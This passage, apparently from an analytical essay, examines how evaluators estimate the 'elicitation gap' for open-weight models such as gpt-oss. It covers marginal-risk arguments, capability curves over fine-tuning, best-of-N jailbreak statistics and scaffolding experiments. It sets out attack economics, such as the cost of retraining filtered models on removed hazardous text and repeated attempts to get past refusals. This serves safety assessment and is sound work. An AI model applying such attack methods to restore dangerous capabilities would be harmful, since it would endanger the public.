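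The figure for o3 matters more to the argument than the one for gpt-oss, because OpenAI's case relied on o3 being below the threshold. Assuming gpt-oss could have been High only if the generally stronger o3 was too, Greenblatt's numbers imply that if OpenAI was wrong about o3, there is about a 71% chance (25/35) that it was also wrong about gpt-oss. On this view, the gap between the two models provides little protection, and most of the uncertainty is about where High begins. These are one person's rough guesses, but they show how an error in judging the reference model carries over to the next one.

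Greenblatt also suspected that OpenAI's filtering of the pretraining data did little, because gpt-oss did not seem noticeably worse at any biology task, including virology. But he gave a 40% chance that the filtering had a big effect. If it did, the elicitation gap would be larger than OpenAI's fine-tuning suggests, because an attacker could train the model on the removed material.

He also noted that the experts had commented on the method, and that it was unclear what they thought of the overall conclusion. METR's published account supports this, because OpenAI asked METR to help improve the tests, not to judge the release. METR agreed that OpenAI had implemented five urgent changes, but that is not an endorsement of the finding that gpt-oss was below High.

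Some readers thought gpt-oss was much less dangerous than its scores suggested. One reply to Greenblatt argued that OpenAI had tuned the model heavily for benchmarks, and that in outside testing on private or unusual benchmarks it scored below o4-mini, the largest Qwen models and sometimes much smaller models. The commenter also thought it invented facts too often to be useful and put the risk at next to zero. OpenAI's own figures partly support the complaint about invented facts. On a test of questions about people, without a browser, gpt-oss gave wrong answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

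Greenblatt found the benchmark argument plausible but replied that many other open models probably have the same problem. gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench also weakens the argument somewhat, because the procedures in that benchmark are not available online. A browser could correct some of the invented facts. Poor general reliability would still make the model less useful for a long and delicate project, so the argument is a reason to expect less harm, but far from a reason to expect none.

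Another commenter, with laboratory experience, doubted that written tests could predict success in making a weapon, because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample or how much force to use when crushing cells. The commenter concluded that nobody really knows how much biological risk these models pose. This weakens the evidence in both directions, since a model could beat the experts on paper and still leave a novice unable to do the work, or score modestly and still supply the one piece of advice the novice lacked. SecureBio has been moving away from tests of knowledge alone. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, say a central aim of its work in 2025 was to find out whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, not just whether it knows biology.

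Zhang quotes a broader version of Greenblatt's doubt from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the research institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." His claim seems too strong for a weak model that fails every relevant test by a wide margin. It fits gpt-oss better, since that model beat some expert baselines and fell short of others. Anthropic had a similar difficulty that month. Even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

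### Whether a marginal comparison removes the need for a margin

OpenAI's second argument was that releasing gpt-oss adds little danger if people can already download models that are about as capable. Greenblatt agreed that the tests gave fairly strong evidence of this. Because the argument does not depend on T, the unknown threshold where High begins, an assessor might hope to do without a safety margin.

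Part of the uncertainty about attackers does cancel. Call the new model N and its best existing rival R. With an attacker's full effort A, the new model's lead is

C_N(A) − C_R(A) = [C_N(E) − C_R(E)] + [G_N − G_R].

The first bracket is the lead when the evaluator fine-tunes both models with effort E. The second is the difference between their elicitation gaps. If an attacker's extra work would add 10 points to either model, the lead stays the same however large the effort gap is. The assessor needs a margin only in case the new model would improve more than its rival.

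OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals for harm, so it did not measure the first bracket. The resulting error is on the cautious side. Wallace and colleagues point out that another open model that beats gpt-oss without this fine-tuning is probably more capable. The comparison is less informative where gpt-oss scores higher.

The second bracket is also unknown. Gpt-oss may have had less room to improve than its rivals, but it is cheaper to work with. OpenAI designed it to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is far too little for DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. A small group could run many more experiments on gpt-oss for the same money, and might end up with a more dangerous model than if it had started with an equally capable rival. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores leave out.

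The result also depends on what attackers could use instead. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, as an upper limit on what someone could get from the closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If attackers can't get that much out of o3 in practice, an open model of nearly the same ability adds more to what they can do than the comparison suggests.

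One recommendation that OpenAI rejected was to test a related possibility, in which an attacker uses a closed model for everything it will answer and an open one for the parts it refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models had rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the experiment would give little information about real malicious ones. That is a fair objection to running the experiment on those tasks, but it also means they could not measure the benefit of avoiding refusals, which is one of the main reasons a criminal might want an open model.

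Zhang argues that marginal comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The baseline also rises as more capable open models are released. In an invented example, the threshold is 70, the best open model scores 60, and developers consider an increase of up to 3 points negligible. Four releases that each add 3 points would all pass the marginal test, but together they would take open models to 72, past the threshold. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that this could happen.

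Each company's releases make the next company's marginal risk look smaller, so Greenblatt considers the overall level of risk the more relevant question for avoiding a race to the bottom. He estimated that releasing gpt-oss would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, which is an average over possible outcomes rather than a forecast. He thought the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if other developers were always at least as careful.

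He nevertheless gave the release tentative support, because he expected that in the longer term it would save more lives than it took, partly by helping safety research. In an earlier post, *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, he had argued that people concerned mainly with larger risks, such as human extinction, should not campaign against open models at about this level of ability. He expected releasing more capable models to become harmful on balance. One can therefore reject OpenAI's claim to have ruled out High and still think it was right to release the models.

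It is still sensible for a single developer to ask about marginal risk, since withholding gpt-oss would not have removed Qwen3 from anyone's computer. The commentary *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* accepted OpenAI's two questions, about reaching High and about advancing the frontier, as the right rule, provided that different answers would have stopped the release. That condition is hard to check because OpenAI gave no figure for how large a lead over existing models would have been too much.

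A developer could limit the drift by comparing each release with the open models available on a fixed date, so that the comparison captures the total of many small increases, or by setting an absolute limit that applies whatever its competitors do. Tse and colleagues favour more conservative limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer rely on access controls to reduce the risk. With an absolute limit, the developer must again estimate how far attackers could raise a model's score, so the limit needs its own safety margin.

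## Curves of capability against fine-tuning effort

Most of OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss come from before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show how fast the model was still improving when training stopped. A model whose scores have levelled off needs a smaller safety margin than one that is still improving. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can test the model at several points during training and plot its scores against fine-tuning effort. An assessor can try to extend this capability curve from the evaluator's effort E to the attacker's effort A to estimate C(A), the score the attacker could reach.

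### How to make a curve

The evaluator first removes the model's refusals. Otherwise the early part of the curve would mostly show the model becoming willing to answer, which could look like fast learning. The evaluator then trains the model, saves a copy after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 units of effort, and gives every copy the same test with the same tools.

The next step is to fit a function to the scores. The simplest choice is a log-linear curve,

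C(e) = a + b log₁₀ e,

in which every tenfold increase in effort e adds the same b points. It has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail on any test with a maximum score. The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve that levels off:

C(e) = C₀ + (L − C₀) / (1 + (h/e)ˢ).

Here C₀ is the starting score, L is the ceiling, h is the effort at which the score has made half its total gain, and s sets how steeply the score rises. The assessor can then solve for the effort at which C(e) reaches the capability threshold T, and judge whether an attacker could put in that much effort.

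Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used early scores to predict later ones in ordinary mathematics training, in experiments totalling more than 400,000 chip-hours. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 answers to each. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours because early scores made the fits unstable. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores up to 50,000 chip-hours, then trained on to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the curve. For a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 chip-hours also predicted the scores up to 45,000.

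So extrapolation can work, at least for a stable training method and problems of the same kind as the training data. But these tests extended the curves by factors of only two and about three, while an attacker may have ten or a hundred times the evaluator's budget.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

Although training steps are the easiest unit to record, they are the hardest to compare because the amount of text per step varies so much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study of models trained without hazardous biology text, used steps of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each step produced 8,192 answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Three of those steps could involve more text than the whole 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

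Counting tokens removes that problem but doesn't account for the size of the model. Compute, measured in arithmetic operations, accounts for both tokens and model size. A dollar figure can also include the cost of data and staff, but it goes out of date as prices fall.

The number of attempts is a natural unit when an attacker keeps trying, but attempts can differ greatly in how much compute they use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of getting past a model's refusals, with at most ten attempts each. Against one 7-billion-parameter model, the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate ranged from about 23 trillion to about 400 trillion operations, depending on the method. The paper recommends plotting success against compute and reporting the compute needed to reach a stated level of risk.

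Whatever the unit, the curve describes one training method on one set of data. An attacker with better data or a better method has a different curve, which an evaluator can't find by adding more points to the original. Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61% of problems solved when they calculated the model's last layer with greater numerical precision. Repeating the same training three times gave an error of only about 2 points either way. An evaluator who had used the lower precision could have fitted the data closely and still put the ceiling 9 points too low.

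They also found that some methods that lead in short runs fall behind in long ones. For example, allowing the model longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its final score. An evaluator with a small budget will tend to pick the method that works best early on, and may therefore extrapolate from the wrong one.

Assessors can express the benefit of an improved method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to provide the same benefit. They can do this only after someone has found the improvement.

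### An invented example with two answers

Suppose a model scores 40, 46 and 50 after 1, 10 and 100 units of fine-tuning, and the threshold is 59. The best-fitting log-linear curve is

C(e) = 40.33 + 5 log₁₀ e.

The curve reaches 59 when log₁₀ e is about 3.73, or at roughly 5,400 units of effort. This is 54 times the largest effort the evaluator tested, but a well-funded attacker might manage it.

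The gains may instead be shrinking by a constant factor. The first tenfold increase added 6 points and the second added 4, or two thirds as much. If each further tenfold increase adds two thirds of the gain before it, the total gain from the start approaches 6/(1 − 2/3) = 18 points and the score approaches 58, so no amount of this training would reach the threshold.

| Effort | Measured score | Log-linear curve | Shrinking gains |
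|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 46 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | not tested | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| 10,000 | not tested | 60.3 | 54.4 |

The line misses the measurements by at most two thirds of a point. If the test has 200 questions and the model answers each once, chance alone gives a score near 50% a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the data barely separate the two curves. The second curve's perfect fit is not evidence for it, because it has three adjustable numbers and only three scores to match. Even training ten times as long might not show which curve is right, since their predictions for 1,000 units are only 2.7 points apart.

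The estimated ceiling is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the last score had been 50.2 instead of 50, the ceiling would have been 60 by the same reasoning, which is above the threshold. But the predicted score at 10,000 units would have risen only from 54.4 to 55.2. It is therefore better to predict the score at the attacker's budget than to ask whether the curve ever crosses the threshold.

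If the attacker has 10,000 units, the elicitation gap is about 10 points under the log-linear curve and about 4 if gains shrink. An assessor who can't rule out the log-linear curve needs a margin of at least 10 points. The measured score is only 9 points below the threshold, so the assessor should not approve the release on this evidence.

Cheng and colleagues found the same problem with real models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding ones. Over the first 200 steps, log-linear and S-shaped curves both fitted the scores almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. When both runs were continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics-only model's scores stayed closer to the log-linear curve, which increasingly overestimated the other model's scores as they levelled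 off.

The good early fits are expected, because a short stretch of an S-shaped curve is close to a straight line when effort is on a logarithmic scale. But the two runs used the same model and shared about 90% of their training problems. If different curves can best fit runs this similar, the curve that suited one model is weak evidence about which will suit the next.

Predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics, particularly for coding and planning. This is a concern for dangerous-capability tests, because evaluators usually train models on harmless or partly relevant tasks but want to know about a different, harmful one. A smooth curve on questions that resemble the training data could make them overconfident.

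### The gpt-oss biology curve

Wallace and colleagues published one curve from the biology training of gpt-oss, showing the model's score on long written answers about creating a biological threat. The score rises past the expert baseline of about 20% during the run. The horizontal axis is linear in training steps but has no numbers.

Readers can see the curve's shape and what happened halfway through the run, but not how long the run was, so they can't work out what it cost. If the curve suggested that ten times as much training would be dangerous, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether that would fit the assumed attacker's seven-figure budget.

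The plot also shows the wrong test for setting a margin. The released model refused the test's questions, so much of the climb comes from greater willingness to answer. Wallace and colleagues give only scores before and after training for the two tests of laboratory mistakes, which matter more to the margin.

Two scores aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve, which greatly affects how much training an attacker would need. On TroubleshootingBench, the biology training added 1.1 points and left the model 10.7 points below the experts. If every repeat of the training run added another 1.1 points, an attacker would match the experts with about 11 times OpenAI's training. If each additional 1.1 points instead required a tenfold increase in training, the attacker would need several billion times as much. The 1.1-point gain could also be noise. Plotting scores from three or four intermediate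 copies of the model on a numbered axis would have taken OpenAI little effort and could have ruled out at least the faster of these two rates of improvement.

### Fine-tuning models that never learned the material

*Deep Ignorance* has a better-documented curve. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first filtered out documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 24,453 scientific documents on the subject.

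The attack lasted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues measured its effect with WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous biology, with and without multiple-choice options. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other defences.

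This is good evidence that a modest fine-tuning run on a dataset like this one won't restore the missing knowledge to a model of this size. It doesn't show that the models would resist a million steps, or even 10,000 steps on better data. The attack trained on the same documents twice, so it used only about 150 million tokens of distinct text. If the score levels off in such a run, the model may have learned all it can, or it may only have exhausted the new information in the dataset.

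O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. A rough calculation supports them. The whole attack takes around 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, at about six operations per parameter for each token. An Nvidia H100 working at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about nine hours, for less than $20 if rented at $2 an hour.

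An attacker could also train the model on the documents that the filter removed. If those removed from the main phase were of average length, they would contain about 42 billion tokens, 140 times as many as the tested attack used. One pass through them would take about 1,200 chip-hours and cost roughly $2,400, so the compute needed would not stop the attacker. Much of the text would be harmless, because the filter was deliberately over-inclusive, and a single pass might not fully restore the knowledge.

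O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and a truly hazardous dataset would need rarer expertise. This could deter a small group, but the expense is minor for the attacker that OpenAI assumed. O'Brien and colleagues also note that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it, which is the curve an assessor would most like to have.

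A curve over training steps can reveal little about other methods of attack. In another of their experiments, the filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous topics prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. An attacker with a search tool may therefore make up for much of the missing knowledge without further fine-tuning.

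*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens from the training data, instead of whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow. At 1.8 billion parameters, it made training about 7,000 times less compute-efficient in the unwanted subject. It was also ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading method for making a finished model forget. The factor of 7,000 applies to someone who keeps training on filtered text, so it isn't a safety margin against an attacker who has the missing text.

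### The 367 attempts

The one explicit extrapolation by Wallace and colleagues concerns retries rather than training. Their "hundreds of attempts" for gpt-oss to solve 75% of the professional cybersecurity challenges was 367, to be exact. In an appendix they give the formula behind it, which they call naive. The share of challenges solved within k attempts is

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(kᶜ),

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If c is 1, every attempt is as useful as the first. If c is below 1, later attempts add less, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

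The caption to their plot gives a different target. It says the model would need hundreds of attempts to reach 50%, which it describes as professional human level, although elsewhere they write that they have no human baseline for cybersecurity. Under the formula, going from 50% to 75% solved halves the unsolved share, so kᶜ has to double. If 75% takes 367 attempts, then 50% takes 184 when c is 1 and only 92 when c is 0.5. Neither number fits "hundreds" well. One of the targets may be left over from an earlier draft, and the 75% figure seems safer to use because it appears in both the main text and the appendix.

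The estimate of 367 attempts is still uncertain. Wallace and colleagues don't report fitted values for p and c or a range of uncertainty, and 367 is about 30 times the 12 attempts used for their headline scores. Their formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If it could never solve 30% of them, no number of attempts would bring it to 75%. But an attacker who learns from each failure might need far fewer than 367.

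### Predicting many attempts from a few

A better way to handle retries is to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks instead of fitting a curve to the average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* to predict how often an attacker who keeps trying will get a harmful answer from a model.

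Calculating what 1,000 attempts would achieve directly from the success rates observed in 100 attempts at each request can underestimate success on the hardest requests. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts. Its observed success rate would then be zero, implying that it never works, even though the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is above 99%.

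Feng and colleagues assume instead that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They choose the member of the family that makes the observed counts of successes most likely. A request with no successes then counts as probably hard, not certainly impossible. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, their preferred estimate for a larger number N is

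S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)ᵃ.

The exponent a comes from the fitted distribution and depends on how many very hard requests there are. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, the share that still fails drops from 40% to 16%, a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so the predicted success rate is 84%.

They tested the method on 159 requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and automated judge, using 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Their introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 published results average 1.66. The largest error was an underestimate of about 6 points. They also used 200 attempts to predict how many it would take to reach 95% success. In three cases the predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320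 and 223.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used beta distributions to forecast success on mathematics problems, programming problems and attacks. They explain that fitting a line to the average success rate is misleading because the points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and because the early slope may reflect moderately hard problems that soon stop mattering. They also recommend using most of the attempts on the hardest problems, where making many attempts matters most. OpenAI fitted its formula to the average curve for gpt-oss, so some of this criticism also applies to the 367.

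The beta distribution is still an assumption. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that n attempts per task generally cannot determine the success rate at more than n attempts, even with unlimited tasks. Different mixtures of hard and very hard tasks can produce the same results up to n attempts and then diverge. Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, they calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with results from only 16. Depending on the model and the problems, the highest rate in that range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% for the mathematics problems where it had been widest. An evaluator who wants to extrapolate can therefore gain more from additional attempts at each task than from additional tasks.

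They also showed that a beta forecast can be badly wrong. On a set of 127 school mathematics problems, one of which was far harder than the rest, the forecast understated the remaining failures at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85.

However, Singh and Singh can bound the answer without assuming any distribution. If a share q of tasks is still unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number k lies between q^(k/n) and q. It is at the lower bound if all tasks are equally hard, and at the upper bound if the remaining tasks are impossible. In the example above, 40% of tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts, so between 60% and 99.99% must be solved after 1,000. The more precise prediction of 84% depends on assuming a beta distribution.

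The same bound shows how much a figure like 367 can depend on assumptions. Suppose a model solves 20% of challenges within 12 attempts. By OpenAI's formula, it would need about 460 attempts to solve 75% if c is 0.5, and about 250 if c is 0.6. If all the challenges were equally hard, 75 attempts would be enough, but if the unsolved ones were impossible, the model would never reach 75%. A cautious assessor would plan for 75 attempts unless the pattern of successes showed that difficulty varied widely.

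### Why retries are safer to extrapolate than training

The gains from repeated attempts can be bounded because the model does not change between attempts. Each task has a fixed chance of success per attempt, so the laws of probability determine how the chance of at least one success grows with more attempts. The assessor has to estimate only how the per-attempt chances vary across tasks. Fine-tuning changes those chances, and no comparable law limits how much another thousand steps or a better dataset can change them.

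Predictions about retries are also easier to check than predictions about further fine-tuning. An evaluator who doubts a forecast for 1,000 attempts can often make them, at least on a sample of tasks, but no evaluator can test a fine-tuning forecast by spending a hundred times its own training budget. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) extends the approach to mixtures of several beta distributions and gives confidence intervals that require no further runs of the model. It still finds direct measurement preferable once the evaluator has made as many attempts as the forecast covers.

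The advantage depends on the attempts being fresh and independent. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which the model reads an error message, revises its code and tries again, though a capable attacker would use such methods. An evaluator can handle them by counting each whole session of trial and revision as one attempt.

An attacker can also combine retries with training, but the effects don't simply add up. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics often raised a model's success rate on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts, apparently because training reduced the variety of approaches it tried on each problem. On one planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, however, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for a single attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts. A fine-tuned model that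 does better on one attempt may therefore be less useful than the original to an attacker who can make a thousand. An evaluator should measure success with retries for both the fine-tuned model and a version with only its refusals removed, then use the higher score at the number of attempts the attacker could make.

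## Experiments on how much evaluators miss

Researchers can also measure part of the elicitation gap directly by applying a weaker and a stronger elicitation effort to the same model and comparing the scores. The difference is a lower bound on what the weaker effort missed, since an attacker might do better than the stronger effort. Most of these experiments use harmless tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous skills.

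### METR's GPT-4 experiment

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much safety margin a developer should add for improvements made to a model after a test, by the developer or by people who had stolen the weights. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, building a small website and answering science questions with the help of a browser. It tested models as agents, which means each model ran inside a scaffold, a program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action, carries the action out and reports the result.

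METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The raw pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned, completed 30%. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

METR then kept the June version but rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used a second copy of GPT-4, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. The score rose to 38%, a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant.

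Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. If the errors were independent, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. (They probably weren't fully independent, because the agents attempted the same tasks.) A cautious assessor would therefore base a safety margin on a gain nearer 16 points than the measured 8.

METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. It tentatively added that dramatic further gains seem hard to get once someone has done this competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

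The figures may be too high because METR chose tasks on which it expected its agents to differ, and kept some types of task only if an earlier agent had solved at least one. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the starting score of 5% was probably too low. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, which offered no reinforcement learning, and it left out obvious methods such as training the agent on human demonstrations. With access to the weights, METR might have gained much more than 8 points.

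This conclusion is least reliable for dangerous skills. OpenAI had already worked hard to make GPT-4 good at tasks like METR's, but a developer may never have tried to make its model good at, say, finding out why a virus culture failed. An attacker's fine-tuning could then be the first competent attempt at that skill, and the 25-point jump might be a better guide than the 8-point one.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss are mild evidence against that worry, since biology training added less than 5 points on every test, though the dataset was small. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that commercial fine-tuning failed to bring out everything pretrained models could do on a task where they far outperform people.

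### Better agent software

METR's later work supports its view that a competent agent is hard to improve. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It measured time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in about half of the samples (50.7%). GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Allowing Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

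Scaffolds still matter. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 points if attempts spoiled by a software fault counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds on these questions than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

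Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the scaffolds may have helped more than they would have with it on. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so scaffold design may not explain the whole difference in results. The difference in tools matters little for a safety margin, because an attacker can change the tools as well.

The two results are consistent if most of the gain comes from replacing a mediocre setup with a good one. METR compared scaffolds that skilled teams had already refined, while Starace included an unmodified default. In the 2024 experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. Starace also cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. An evaluator who tries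 only one default scaffold could easily miss 20 or 30 points, and can check for this with little effort by trying two or three others.

Some improvements cost an attacker very little. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) showed that an open-weight model could substantially raise its own score on hacking puzzles using a few dozen dollars of computing and no outside help. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure.

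The gain was less certain for a stronger model on harder work. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how efficiently Claude Opus 5.0 used computing power when planning AI experiments. A more elaborate scaffold made it 1.38 times as efficient at 53% greater total cost, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may have made no difference to efficiency. The central estimate is equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress at the rate new models were improving.

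### Compute-equivalent gain

An eight-point improvement on METR's tasks can't be compared directly with an eight-point improvement on a biology test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converts such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

To calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute K, both with and without the enhancement. They then estimate K′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is K′/K.

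One of their conversions concerns a system that writes many solutions to a mathematics problem and uses a second model, the verifier, to choose the best. Researchers improved the verifier by training it on human marks for every step of a solution instead of on whether the final answer was right. This added about 8 points. Without the improvement, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute had scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, 200 times the compute buys 20 points, and 8 points are worth

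200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the compute.

On the same assumption, a fivefold gain would add about 6 points on this test and a twentyfold gain about 11. The same gains would add more points on a test where scores rise faster with compute.

Often the published results were too sparse for this calculation, so Davidson and colleagues gave a minimum instead. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier was worth more than 26. Some of their other estimates were:

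| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; almost none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times as much |
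| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a verifier | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | About 200 times as much |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science; more than 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, well within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker. The attacker would also have to pay for labour. The improved verifier, for example, needed 800,000 human marks,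 which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

These figures come from a survey of published papers, not new experiments, and selection biases them upwards. Researchers tend to publish enhancements that worked and may choose tests that make the gains look large. When a paper allowed several comparisons on one test, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the largest gain.

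They also showed that these estimates can be fragile. The figure of more than 9 for step-by-step reasoning came from a family of models whose largest member was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When they repeated the calculation with newer models and other tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the result was meaningless. The choice of tests probably explains part of the drop, since few of the new ones involved mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most.

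The unit is also unreliable where extra training compute barely improves the score. For one combination of methods, a fitted line gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. The unit has no meaning for tasks that no model can do without the enhancement, which include many agent tasks. Assessors also can't simply multiply the gains from different enhancements. Gains of 5 and 20 are unlikely to combine to 100, because the two enhancements may fix some of the same mistakes.

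So the survey is good evidence that many improvements requiring few resources help a model as much as several times the training compute would, but it is poor evidence for any exact multiple. Developers had also applied far fewer enhancements to the models it covers than they apply to models now.

### Reasoning training

About six months after METR's experiment, OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much this training improved performance.

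Epoch AI, a research group, fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of non-reasoning models from one company, then used it to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about a 9-fold increase in training compute. Across three science and mathematics tests and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times the compute, with a central value of about 10. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, each equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in compute.

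The estimate is rough because the companies don't say which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It also ignored other improvements in training methods, so it may have underestimated the gain.

GPT-4o had already received extensive, competent fine-tuning, so reasoning training is a clear exception to the idea that little can be gained after that. METR's lesson held for the methods it had tried, which were better prompts, tools and light fine-tuning. An evaluator in early 2024 who assumed that an attacker could add at most 8 points would have missed a method that was only months away.

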